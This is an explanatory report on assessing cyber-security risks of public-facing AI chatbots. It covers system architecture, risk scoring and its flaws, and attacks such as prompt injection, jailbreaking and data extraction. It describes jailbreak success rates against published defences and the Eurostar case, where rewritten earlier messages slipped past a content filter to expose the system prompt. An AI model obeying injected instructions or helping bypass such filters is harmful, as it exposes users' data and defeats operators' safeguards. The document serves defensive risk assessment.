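# Cyber-security risk assessment for public-facing AI systems: data poisoning, other attacks and proportionate defences

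## What a public-facing AI system consists of and who can attack it

A public-facing AI system is a deployed system containing an AI model that people outside the organisation can reach, with or without an account. Most are chatbots on the websites and apps of governments, companies and charities. Anyone who can use such a system can also try to abuse it, so the organisation responsible needs to judge the risk. It usually does this through a cyber-security risk assessment, a reasoned account of what could go wrong, how likely and how harmful it would be, and how much defence that justifies. The assessment has to start with the system's parts, because different attacks reach different parts. Typing into a text box, editing a web page, tampering with a file and misusing a staff password each affect a different one.

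### One question, from the text box to the log

GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because the UK government has published a fair amount about how it works. It answers questions using the content of the government's website, GOV.UK. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the government had built it into its mobile app, which then had 563,000 registered users. *GOV.UK Chat*, a description of the system by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes the question "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is a taxpayer's reference number).

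The app sends the question to an application server, which is ordinary website software. The server queues the work and passes data between the other parts. *Pilot technical architecture*, a design record from the chatbot's pilot, lists a job queue, a search store, cloud storage and a feed of changes to the website, alongside two AI models. Much of a public AI system is therefore ordinary software, and the old ways of breaking into websites still work on it.

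The next step is retrieval. An embedding model, which is a smaller AI model, converts the question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the server compares the question's embedding with those of passages in its document store and picks the closest matches. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team then re-ranks the matches using weights that favour more current and relevant pages. Fetching documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, offline stage that fills the store, in which software cuts documents into chunks and computes an embedding for each. Because the store is filled in advance, someone who alters a document can affect answers given days later.

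The server now combines the system prompt (standing instructions on the chatbot's role, tone and limits), the retrieved passages and the user's question into a single prompt. It sends this to a large language model, which generates an answer a word or word-fragment at a time. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts GOV.UK Chat's model for the government. The instructions tell the model to disregard its training and use only GOV.UK content, but the model can still draw on that training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of such systems to this step. The model receives data and instructions through a single channel, so text that someone planted as data can work as an instruction, which makes prompt injection possible.

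An output filter may check the answer for problems such as personal data or abuse before the user sees it. In its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), France's national cyber-security agency, ANSSI, places filters on both the model's input and output as an extra layer of defence. The server also writes the exchange to a log. The log is useful evidence after an attack, but it also accumulates personal information that people have typed, such as details about their taxes and families.

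### Parts that only some systems have

The language model comes already trained. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training run, a developer has the model predict the next piece of text in a vast body of general data, much of it scraped from the public web. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve those predictions, and in the process the model learns language and facts. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller run that adapts the model using, for example, sample answers written by people or human judgements of which of two answers is better. Every chatbot of this kind depends on a pretrained model, but only some organisations also fine-tune one on their own data, such as past customer emails. GOV.UK Chat's team preferred retrieval because the website's content changes so often, according to the archived government page *GOV.UK Chat*. When a rule changes,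 the team can update a page, whereas a fine-tuned model would need more training.

Tools turn a chatbot into an agent, a model that can take actions such as reading email, changing records or running commands. Software around the model carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds the result back as new input, and repeats. An agent with a refund tool, for example, can wrongly pay a refund as well as give a wrong answer about refunds. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, lists agents among the assets at risk, partly because they often hold elevated credentials.

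User accounts and stored memory usually go together. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains that the service uses a code tied to the user's government login to group that person's interactions into a history, so that conversations can continue over several sessions. Accounts let an operator bar an abuser, but they also mean that stolen data would be linked to names. If memory feeds into later prompts, hostile text saved in one session may still be included in prompts days later.

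Some systems also learn from their users, through ratings or by reusing conversations as training data. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber-security centre, warns that people can manipulate a model that depends on feedback by giving it incorrect feedback. For example, Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 Twitter chatbot, was designed to learn from its interactions. Users flooded it with racist and misogynistic messages. Within 24 hours it was producing similar messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

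### Who can write to each part

NIST sorts attackers by what they can control. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the model, and one with resource control can change documents or web pages that the system will take in while it runs. Training data control lets an attacker alter the training examples, and model control lets them alter the weights. Even a skilled attacker cannot mount an attack without the kind of control it requires, so it is useful to check who can write to each part of the system.

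| Part | Who can write to it | Kind of control, in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Question box | Anyone, including anonymous users where there is no login | Query access |
| System prompt, filters, application code | The operator's employees and software suppliers | None of the four: needs an insider or a break-in |
| Document store | Employees who publish; any web author, if the system fetches from the open web | Resource control |
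| Content that tools bring in | Anyone who can send an email or edit a record that the agent reads | Resource control |
| Stored memory | The account holder; indirectly, authors of whatever the model has read | Query access or resource control |
| Pretraining data | Authors of the web pages that the developer collects | Training data control |
| Fine-tuning data and feedback | Employees and data suppliers; users, if the developer trains on their conversations or ratings | Training data control |
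| Model weights | The developer and the hosting supplier; anyone who redistributes a copy | Model control |
| Logs | Users, through what they type; employees with access to the storage | None of the four, unless the logs become training data |

In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data passes from people the operator does not control into a part of the system that the operator relies on. The question box is an obvious trust boundary. The document store is a less obvious one, and it varies far more between systems. GOV.UK Chat retrieves only GOV.UK content, so an outsider who wants to plant a false page there must first obtain somebody's publishing rights. If the same model searched the open web, anyone who can publish a web page could try to plant false content. Ammann and colleagues describe attacks that change the store directly and attacks that change the sites it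 draws from, and they call the risk exposure of a public chatbot "fundamentally different" from that of an internal tool.

An attacker's access determines which attacks are possible, but a risk assessment also needs to consider who would want to attack. NCSC-IE distinguishes state-aligned groups, which tend to be well funded and skilled, from criminals seeking money and activists with a cause. It also warns about insiders, who can do damage without malice, for example by using unapproved AI tools. A public chatbot also attracts people outside these categories, such as bored or curious users and customers hoping for a screenshot worth sharing. Most of them have only query access.

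### Developers and operators

The developer is the organisation that trains or adapts the model, and the operator is the one that runs the deployed system and is responsible for its security. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) makes much the same distinction and allows one organisation to hold both roles. The operator's tasks depend on how it obtained the model.

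An operator that buys a service either sends its prompts to a model on somebody else's machines or rents the whole chatbot. It can seldom inspect the training data or the weights, and the supplier may change the model while the service is running. The operator can influence the supplier mainly through the contract. ASD's ACSC advises customers to find out whether the supplier will retrain on their inputs, and to have the contract state who does what in an incident. In NCSC-IE's survey of Irish public bodies, cloud-based language models were the most common kind in use, though only twelve of the 77 people invited replied.

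An operator that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, runs the model itself and decides when it changes. It also has to secure the machines and check that the file is genuine, because anybody can alter a copy and upload it again. The UK code requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, for this check. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, but it doesn't show what went into the training. An operator that fine-tunes the model also becomes a developer, with its own training data to protect.

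An organisation that trains a model in-house is both its developer and its operator. It can trace every training example if it kept records, and it has to defend every part in the table. Few operators pretrain a large language model, but many train smaller models, for example to sort incoming messages.

### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a council runs a housing chatbot that saves conversations. Those conversations are an asset, which means something worth protecting. A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, such as a violent former partner who wants to find one of the tenants. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat could exploit. In this example, the server sends a conversation to anyone who supplies its number, without checking that it is theirs. The impact is the resulting harm, in this case the exposure of the tenant's new address. Risk combines how likely this is to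 happen with how severe the impact would be.

The leaked address is a failure of confidentiality, which means keeping information from people with no right to it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as they should be. It fails if someone edits a page in the document store so that the chatbot gives out a fraudster's phone number as the council's. Availability means that the system works when people need it. It fails if a flood of automated questions uses up the month's budget for a hosted model. NIST adds a category for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the restrictions on a system's outputs. For example, a stranger who gets the housing chatbot to write scam emails creates a problem for the council even without stealing or breaking anything.

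The flaw in the example, a missing ownership check in the housing chatbot, had nothing to do with AI. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written for the British government by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, classes a vulnerability as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because of machine learning, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without any AI. Poor input checking appears under both headings, as software when an attacker slips commands into a database query and as AI when the commands go into a model. This distinction is sound, but the report applies it loosely, labelling insider threats as AI vulnerabilities even though they also exist without machine learning. It is useful to operators for staffing, because a conventional web-security team can find the missing ownership check but may not know how to test the model.

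### Security, safety and plain error

Security concerns harm that an adversary brings about. Safety concerns harm to people from the system's behaviour, whatever the cause. An error is a wrong output that nobody deliberately caused. These categories overlap and can look identical to the user. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong tax deadline may have misreported a correct page or accurately repeated one that someone had tampered with. To identify a security problem, an assessor can ask whether the harm would have happened without an adversary.

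Tessa, an American chatbot, shows how easy it is to get this wrong. Researchers led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), their version could only choose among prewritten replies. The company Cass ran it for NEDA as a free service. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week through a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took it down within a day of receiving her screenshots.

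NEDA first blamed an attack. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told reporters of a 600% surge in traffic and of "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". She added that off-message replies made up only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that she also insisted the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", while Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, was still trying to work out how a "closed system" had produced such content. In WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), Fitzsimmons-Craft said she did not know how the advice had got in either.

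Rauws later gave NPR a different account, saying that in 2022 Cass had made a "systems upgrade" that included a question-and-answer feature using generative AI, which let Tessa compose its own replies. He said NEDA's contract covered the change, but Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused it.

The evidence is mostly what the two organisations told journalists, but it suggests fairly clearly that an attack was not the cause. Maxwell's opening question was one that any visitor might ask, and there had been earlier problems. In October 2022 NEDA had passed on screenshots of Tessa urging a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit, and Rauws mentioned another episode early in 2023, which he tied to the generative feature. (He attributed the snack advice to prewritten text, which Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written.) People may well have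 been trying to trick Tessa that May, but blocking them all would not have changed the answer Maxwell got.

Under the adversary test, Tessa was a safety failure rather than a security incident. NCSC-IE nevertheless includes it in a cyber-security assessment, attributing it to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. Including it makes sense because the supplier, Cass, could change the most sensitive part of the system, and an attacker inside Cass would have had the same access. The charity whose name was on the chatbot did not know that this part had changed.

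## How a security risk assessment is done, and how far its numbers can be trusted

NEDA might have caught the change to Tessa if one person there had been responsible for the chatbot's risks and the contract had obliged Cass to tell that person about upgrades. A security risk assessment should produce arrangements like these. The assessor sets the scope, lists the assets, and works out who might attack them and how. The assessor then estimates the likelihood and impact of each attack, compares the result with the risk the organisation will accept, and chooses a treatment, an owner and the events that will trigger a review. Most of this takes patience and a good knowledge of the system. Estimating likelihood is harder, and published guidance helps least with that step.

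### The Irish assessment of 2026

NCSC-IE's assessment for Irish public bodies is a useful example because it covers the early steps in detail and contains no likelihood scores. The agency worked in five phases. It reviewed standards, guidance and industry threat reports, and checked its design with GovCORE, a group through which it consults public bodies. It then surveyed that group, interviewed people from a selection of public bodies, and wrote up the results.

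The twelve people who answered the survey came from eight government departments and four agencies. Nine said they had policies and some basic security controls for AI. Eleven were concerned about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without approval. Seven named data quality as a challenge, seven named data protection and six named a lack of skilled staff. Each person's answer changes a percentage by about eight points. If the twelve were a random sample, nine out of twelve would fit a true share anywhere from about a half to nine-tenths. The sample was not random, because 65 other people did not reply. The survey is reasonable evidence of what some Irish officials worry about, but it has no data on how often anyone attacks their systems.

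NCSC-IE also divides a system's life into five stages and gives an invented scenario for each:

- **Design:** a public body picks a model whose bias towards a foreign state skews its diplomatic advice.
- **Development:** state-sponsored attackers break into the environment where a public body is building a medical diagnostic tool.
- **Deployment:** a criminal takes over AI agents that handle tax refunds.
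- **Maintenance:** a disgruntled employee falsifies the data behind an electricity grid's forecasts.
- **End-of-life:** spies tamper with water-monitoring software that is awaiting retirement.

Going through the stages draws useful attention to periods when few people are thinking about attacks, such as the last months before a system closes. The scenarios are less useful for judging risk, because NCSC-IE follows most of them through to investigations, penalties and lost public trust, and each extra detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Its real case studies don't show how often attacks happen either. They include Tessa and the American property company Zillow, which lost around $300 million after its pricing model overvalued homes, and both failures happened without an attacker.

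### From scope to threat model

The tax scenario shows how the early steps fit together. A public body uses AI agents to sort tax cases, apply rules and take follow-up actions. The agents rely on a commercial language model in the cloud and are coordinated by separate software, the orchestration platform. A criminal exploits a flaw in that platform and gains control of the agents.

The team sets the scope first because it determines which parts they will examine. A team that assessed only the language model would miss this attack, because the flaw is in the software around the model. The scope should also list what the team has left out, such as the payment system, and who is responsible for assessing it.

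NCSC-IE suggests listing assets in six groups: data, identity and access systems, computing infrastructure (including the models), agents, operational processes, and suppliers. In this scenario, the assets include taxpayers' records, the agents' credentials and the refund process. The criminal makes money by corrupting the refund process, which is easy to overlook as an asset because nobody can steal it. The assessor then considers who would want these assets and what access those people already have. A criminal wants refunds, a foreign intelligence service might want the records, and a resentful employee may already have a password.

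A threat model combines these lists to describe how particular attackers could reach particular assets. In the tax scenario, the criminal exploits the platform's flaw, makes the agents skip the fraud checks, triggers refunds in bulk and copies taxpayers' data out through the agents' connections to other systems. Listing these steps in order shows where a defence could interrupt the attack. The public body could patch the platform faster, narrow the agents' permissions, cap automatic refunds, or move the fraud check to a system that the agents cannot switch off. NCSC-IE puts a missing AI threat model first among the design-stage risks.

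### What the threat catalogues leave out

A team that relies on its own imagination will miss attacks, so assessors also use published catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), the entries in ATLAS draw on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. This evidence shows that a technique can work, but not how often attackers use it against, say, council chatbots.

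OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a shorter "top ten" list of risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. Several of the threat types in the Irish assessment match entries on the first list, including excessive agency, where an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. This risk is serious for the tax agents but hardly applies to a chatbot with no tools. A risk's place on the list is a reason to consider it, but the assessor still has to work out whether it applies and how likely it is.

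In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel and colleagues at MITRE go a step further by linking the threats to safeguards ("controls") from NIST's standard catalogue. They divide a system into its environment, platform, model and data, and provide questions for assessors to ask the people who run it. The questions are of practical help, but *SAFE-AI* covers only three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process: preparing, selecting controls and checking that the controls work. A reader can find safeguards against data poisoning without learning how likely it is.

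NIST itself is preparing a broader guide, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies NIST's general cyber-security framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the framework, it proposes a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. Identifying and recording the likelihoods and impacts of threats has priority 1 for securing AI systems. The accompanying advice names kinds of attack, such as data leakage and data poisoning, but offers no method for estimating how likely they are.

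This document is still a preliminary draft, and its name is changing. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By November NIST had renamed the project's web page *Cyber SI Profile* and listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The draft itself still has the older name, as does *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued in August and which anticipates another draft. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. Some agencies still use "AI", according to a December report by Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Readers may therefore need to search for both names to find the profile.

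### Scoring likelihood and impact

Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public-sector teams, assessors score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two. The bands below omit some of the toolkit's scales, such as those for staff turnover, complaints and media coverage.

| Score | Probability | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens | Downtime |
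|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | £1,000–£5,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | £5,000–£20,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | £20,000–£100,000 | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 | Over 24 hours |

Fixed bands are an improvement on words like "possible", which two colleagues may understand quite differently, but these bands don't specify a time period. An attack with a 4% chance of happening in any one month scores 1. Its chance of happening over a year is about 39%, which scores 3. A team has to choose a period, usually a year, and use it for every risk.

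Before adopting the impact bands, a team should also notice the judgements they contain. The thresholds for costs to citizens are a tenth of those for the organisation, so a £150,000 loss is moderate if the department bears it and catastrophic if the public does. That seems defensible, since citizens did not choose to run the system. The downtime scale is harder to defend for a chatbot, because a 25-hour outage would score 5, the same as a loss of several million pounds, even if the website behind it kept working.

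The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends estimating likelihood from a mixture of historical data, model tests, expert judgement and experiments during early releases, though it acknowledges that historical data are lacking. The first two sources are also weaker for attacks than for accidents. The suggested historical measures are things like uptime, user errors and bugs. The suggested model tests measure accuracy, but a model that is very accurate on ordinary questions can still fail when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. A team assessing security risks will therefore depend mainly on experts and experiments.

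### Appetite, treatment and review

The assessor next compares each risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept. The toolkit has five levels of appetite: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. Its security entries for the last three are too vague for a team to decide whether a score of 12, for example, is acceptable. A "cautious" department accepts "limited" security risks, an "open" one shows "cautious acceptance" and an "eager" one is "willing to accept" them, and all three are to have "appropriate security measures" in place. The "averse" level is too strict. It allows no tolerance for loss or damage from prompt injection, and since models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, a department that took it literally could hardly run a public chatbot. The toolkit tells departments to replace these examples with their own, and they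 should include numerical thresholds when they do.

If a risk exceeds the appetite, the organisation has to treat it. In the tax scenario, it could reduce the risk by capping automatic refunds, or avoid it by not letting agents pay refunds. It could transfer part of the risk through insurance or a contract that makes the supplier pay for certain failures, though neither would make taxpayers' leaked records private again. Or it could accept the risk, which should be a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it.

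The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* defines transfer as passing risk to the third parties "best placed to manage it". One of its examples is telling users that they rely on a system's outputs at their own risk and must check them. A trained official may be able to check them, but a member of the public who asks a government chatbot about a tax deadline usually cannot, so on a public-facing system such a warning passes the risk to the people least able to manage it.

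Some risk remains after any treatment, and the assessor compares this residual risk with the risk appetite again. Each risk needs an owner, a named person with the authority and budget to act. It also needs a review trigger, an event that reopens the assessment, such as a new model version, a new tool or data source, or an incident. Organisations usually record all this in a risk register, with a row for each risk.

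Triggers are especially important for AI systems because small changes can have surprising effects. Megas and colleagues warn that some of the resulting risks are "unknowable ahead of time", and that the only way to find out what a change to a model will do may be to make it and test the result. They recommend recording every change to the hardware, software, settings and training data. An operator that rents its model can do this only if the supplier announces changes to it.

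### Why multiplied scores mislead

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood scores against impact scores. The simplest way to check one is to compare its rankings with expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. A 10% chance of losing £50,000 has an expected loss of £5,000. An organisation that faced many such risks would lose about £5,000 per risk on average.

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix divides probability, and losses up to £1 million, into equal thirds numbered 1 to 3, and scores each risk by multiplying the two numbers. Risk A has a probability of 0.32 and a loss of £950,000, which are in the lowest and highest thirds, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. Risk B has a probability of 0.35 and a loss of £350,000, which are both in the middle third, so it scores 2 ×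 2 = 4. The matrix ranks B above A, but A's expected loss is £304,000 and B's is £122,500.

The error arises because the bands treat probabilities of 0.32 and 0.35 as different but losses of £350,000 and £650,000 as the same. Finer bands make the error rarer but don't remove it. The UK toolkit, which has five bands on each scale, scores a 19% chance of losing £990,000 as 2 × 4 = 8 and a 21% chance of losing £60,000 as 3 × 3 = 9. It therefore ranks the second risk higher, even though the first has an expected loss of £188,100, about fifteen times the second's £12,600.

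The open-ended top band also distorts the scores. A 4% chance of losing £20 million has an expected loss of £800,000, but it scores only 1 × 5 = 5, well below the score for the £12,600 risk. Cox found that matrices do worst when likely events tend to cause small losses and unlikely ones large losses. Security risks often follow that pattern. People try every day to make public chatbots swear, whereas theft of the whole conversation store is rare and very costly.

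A matrix is still a quick way to separate obviously serious risks from trivial ones, and it gives people from different departments a shared list to discuss. But organisations should not use it to decide which of two medium risks to spend money on reducing.

### Ranges and simulation

Expected loss gives a better ranking, but it treats a certain loss of £10,000 and a 1% chance of losing £1 million as equal, although a small charity might survive losing £10,000 and close after losing £1 million. It also requires single figures for probability and cost, when the assessor may have little idea of either. A common alternative is to give ranges and have software calculate the losses they imply.

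Suppose the council with the housing chatbot thinks the chance of someone stealing stored conversations in the coming year is between 5% and 30%, and is 90% sure that a theft would cost between £20,000 and £500,000 (these numbers are invented). In a Monte Carlo simulation, the software draws a probability from the first range and uses a random number to determine whether a theft occurs. If one does, the software draws a cost from the second range. It repeats this many thousands of times, and each run represents one possible year.

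The council also has to decide how likely the different values within each range are. One option is to treat every probability between 5% and 30% as equally plausible and to use a lognormal distribution for costs, in which most thefts are fairly cheap and a few are very expensive. The average loss is then about £28,000 a year. The council would lose nothing in more than four-fifths of the simulated years, but over £250,000 in about 3% of them and over £500,000 in just under 1%. For a council with £100,000 in reserve, those last two figures are far more useful than the average or a matrix score of 8.

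The simulation adds no information about thieves. If the 5% to 30% range is wrong, every result based on it is wrong too, and a different cost distribution would change the chance of a very large loss. The advantage is that colleagues can see each guess and dispute it separately. The council can also test how much each guess affects the result. The expected loss is about £8,000 with the probability fixed at 5% and about £48,000 at 30%, so better evidence on likelihood would be valuable here. Simulation takes more work than a matrix, so a team with forty risks might sensibly use a matrix to sort them first and simulate only the few that could change a decision.

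### Can anyone estimate how likely an attack is?

A sceptic can object that ranges only disguise the problem, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack on an AI system in the first place. The argument has four premises:

1. A sound estimate of likelihood needs a record of how often similar events have happened.
2. For attacks on AI systems, that record barely exists.
3. Attackers adapt to defences, so past rates would be a poor guide even if we had them.
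4. The systems change too, so a rate measured on last year's version may not apply to this year's.

If all four are true, any likelihood score is a guess, and multiplying it by a cost only makes the guess look more precise.

The first premise is the weakest. People make useful forecasts of events with little precedent by combining the evidence they have and giving a wide range. Assessors can also check whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. However, security experts seldom find out whether their estimates of AI attacks were right, and good calibration on other questions may not carry over. That is a reason to use wide ranges and to ask several experts separately before they confer.

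The second premise is largely true of whole attacks but less true of their parts. Four things must happen for a false page planted in a chatbot's document store to cause harm: someone must try to plant it, they must obtain publishing rights, the chatbot must retrieve the page, and a user must act on it before staff notice. Suppose the council puts these at 50%, 10%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier stages have succeeded. Multiplying them gives a 1% chance of harm. Some stages are much easier to study than the whole attack. Stolen passwords are an old problem with plenty of data, and the council can measure retrieval by planting a harmless test page. The same approach works for estimating the chance that poisoned data reaches a training set.

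Breaking an attack into stages can also give false comfort. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 16%. The stages may be linked, because an attacker skilled enough to steal publishing rights is probably also good at writing a page that the chatbot will retrieve. The calculation covers only the attack route that the assessors thought of.

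The third premise is true, but attackers adapt in every area of security, and insurers still price burglary cover. For a public chatbot, the assessor can often avoid this problem by assuming that somebody will try an attack, since trying takes almost no effort, and estimating how often an attempt succeeds. A success rate from testing applies only to the attacks the testers tried, so it is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. The fourth premise is also true, and it is a reason to put an expiry date on every estimate and repeat the tests after each change.

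Another response is to decide on impact alone. The assessor assumes that the attack succeeds and considers whether the organisation could tolerate the result. The public body plainly could not tolerate a successful attack on the tax agents, so it caps refunds or requires a person to approve them, without estimating the attack's probability. This works well when an easy change removes the worst outcome, but not as a general rule, because almost any system has some imaginable catastrophe, and impact alone is not enough to decide which of two catastrophes to deal with first. The team also still has to judge likelihood when it decides which scenarios are realistic enough to discuss.

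The sceptic's argument is strong against single figures and against scores that claim enough precision to separate an 8 from a 9. It is much weaker against ranges, because a decision often comes out the same across the whole range. Suppose the housing council could halve the chance of theft by deleting old conversations automatically, at a cost of £2,000 a year. This would save about £4,000 a year on average at the 5% end of its range, and about £24,000 at the 30% end. Both savings exceed the cost, so the council should do it even without knowing the true probability.

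## Attacks that arrive through the public interface

The housing council could justify deleting old conversations without knowing exactly how likely a theft was, but it had to know how somebody might steal them. Outsiders mainly attack a public chatbot by sending it messages or by putting text where the chatbot will later read it, and they don't need a stolen password for either.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the question box, and indirect if the attacker hides it in a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Jailbreaking is getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a scam email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaking as a user working against the model's designer, and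 prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. Direct injection fits neither description well, because the user is working against the operator.

An operator can avoid most of this confusion by asking who an attack would harm. Users who manipulate their own conversations can usually reach only the data and tools available to those conversations, whereas indirect injection lets a stranger misuse someone else's conversation.

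| Attack | What the attacker needs | What is at stake | Design choice that limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | A question box | Reputation; some help to wrongdoers | A narrow task and checks on output |
| Direct prompt injection | A question box | Whatever the conversation can reach, including tools | Permissions no wider than that user's own |
| Indirect prompt injection | A way to place text that the model will read | Other people's data; harmful actions on their accounts | No powerful tools or private data while the model handles outside text |
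| Data extraction | A question box, and private data within the model's reach | Confidentiality | Keeping out of reach anything the user may not see |
| Model extraction | A very large number of answers | The developer's investment | Limits on each user's volume |
| Resource exhaustion | A question box without limits | Money or availability | Limits per user and a spending cap |
| Ordinary web flaws | A mistake in the code around the model | Anything up to other users' accounts | Checks on the server; model output treated as untrusted |

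### What an anonymous user can gain

An operator should assume that a determined user will eventually jailbreak its chatbot. Nasr and colleagues attacked two published defences against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of attacks. Their attacking software used the model's responses to refine its wording. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

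The damage is often smaller than those figures suggest. Someone who gets the housing chatbot to write scam emails could have tried the same trick on the same commercial model elsewhere, so the chatbot adds little to the number of scams. The council mostly suffers some embarrassment and pays for the generated text. The damage can be greater if a chatbot holds specialised information or can commit its operator to a payment.

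Private data can be within a chatbot's reach in its prompt, in the systems its tools can query, and in the model's weights. The prompt is the easiest to get at. Researchers at the ACTION AI Institute studied 20 chatbot plugins, the ready-made components that organisations add to their websites. Three plugins, used by more than 500 websites, included the system prompt in web traffic sent from the visitor's own browser. Three plugins, on more than 250 university websites, exposed documents that administrators had supplied. Reading the exposed material takes no skill with language models, and some of the documents may have held non-public details such as email addresses.

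For tools, the remedy is an ordinary permission check before the data reaches the model. If the housing chatbot looks up a tenancy, the server should fetch only the record of the tenant who has logged in, whatever record the model's output specifies. Data in the model's weights is harder to protect, because a fine-tuned model can repeat passages from its training data and has no record of who may see which sentence. If a council fine-tunes a public chatbot on tenants' emails, no later permission check can remove them from the model, so it is much safer to keep them out of the training data.

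In model extraction, an attacker collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This copies the model's behaviour without access to its weights. An operator that rents a general-purpose model has little to lose, because the model belongs to the supplier, but a company that sells access to its own specialised model might lose its main product. Limits on query volume slow the copying, though a patient attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

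The same lack of limits lets an attacker run up a bill. The security firm Quarkslab describes an audit in which its testers could send a large number of prompts because nothing capped consumption. Suppose each answer costs the council a penny and its monthly budget is £2,000 (both figures are invented). The budget covers 200,000 answers, which a script asking five questions a second would use up in about eleven hours. A hard spending cap stops further charges but leaves the chatbot unavailable for the rest of the month, which may be what the attacker wanted. The council also needs limits for each user or network address, and a cheap fallback such as ordinary search.

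### Eurostar and the code around the model

In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published four weaknesses that its tester Ross Donald had found in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his account at length. With each new message, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation back to the server. Messages could carry a cryptographic signature proving that they had passed the content filter, but the server verified only the signature on the latest one. A user could therefore rewrite earlier messages, and the model would receive them as though they had passed the filter.

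Donald used this gap to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also found that the chat window displayed the model's output as live web code, so an answer could contain a script. The server accepted invented conversation and message numbers, though he did not test whether these would give him access to another customer's conversation.

Neither Donald nor Eurostar reports any harm to customers. Donald wrote that the prompt injection "did not expose other users' data". In City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, a Eurostar spokesperson said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Both say Eurostar has fixed the flaws, although Donald was unsure whether every fix was complete.

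A developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, thinks that most of this was not a vulnerability. In mldangelo's view, a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact, and Donald showed neither. Steering a help chatbot that has no tools only changes the text it produces, and system prompts are hardly secret, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. The script ran only in Donald's own browser, and bug-bounty programmes usually refuse to pay for that kind of weakness.

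Mldangelo is right about severity, but the definition is too narrow, because a risk assessment has to record weaknesses before anyone demonstrates harm. The clearest example is the unverified conversation numbers at Eurostar, which resemble the housing chatbot's missing ownership check. Whether the Eurostar weakness was serious depended on how the server stored and replayed conversations, which the test did not establish. Checking that a conversation belongs to the person asking for it is routine and takes little work, so an operator should do it without waiting to find out how serious the weakness is.

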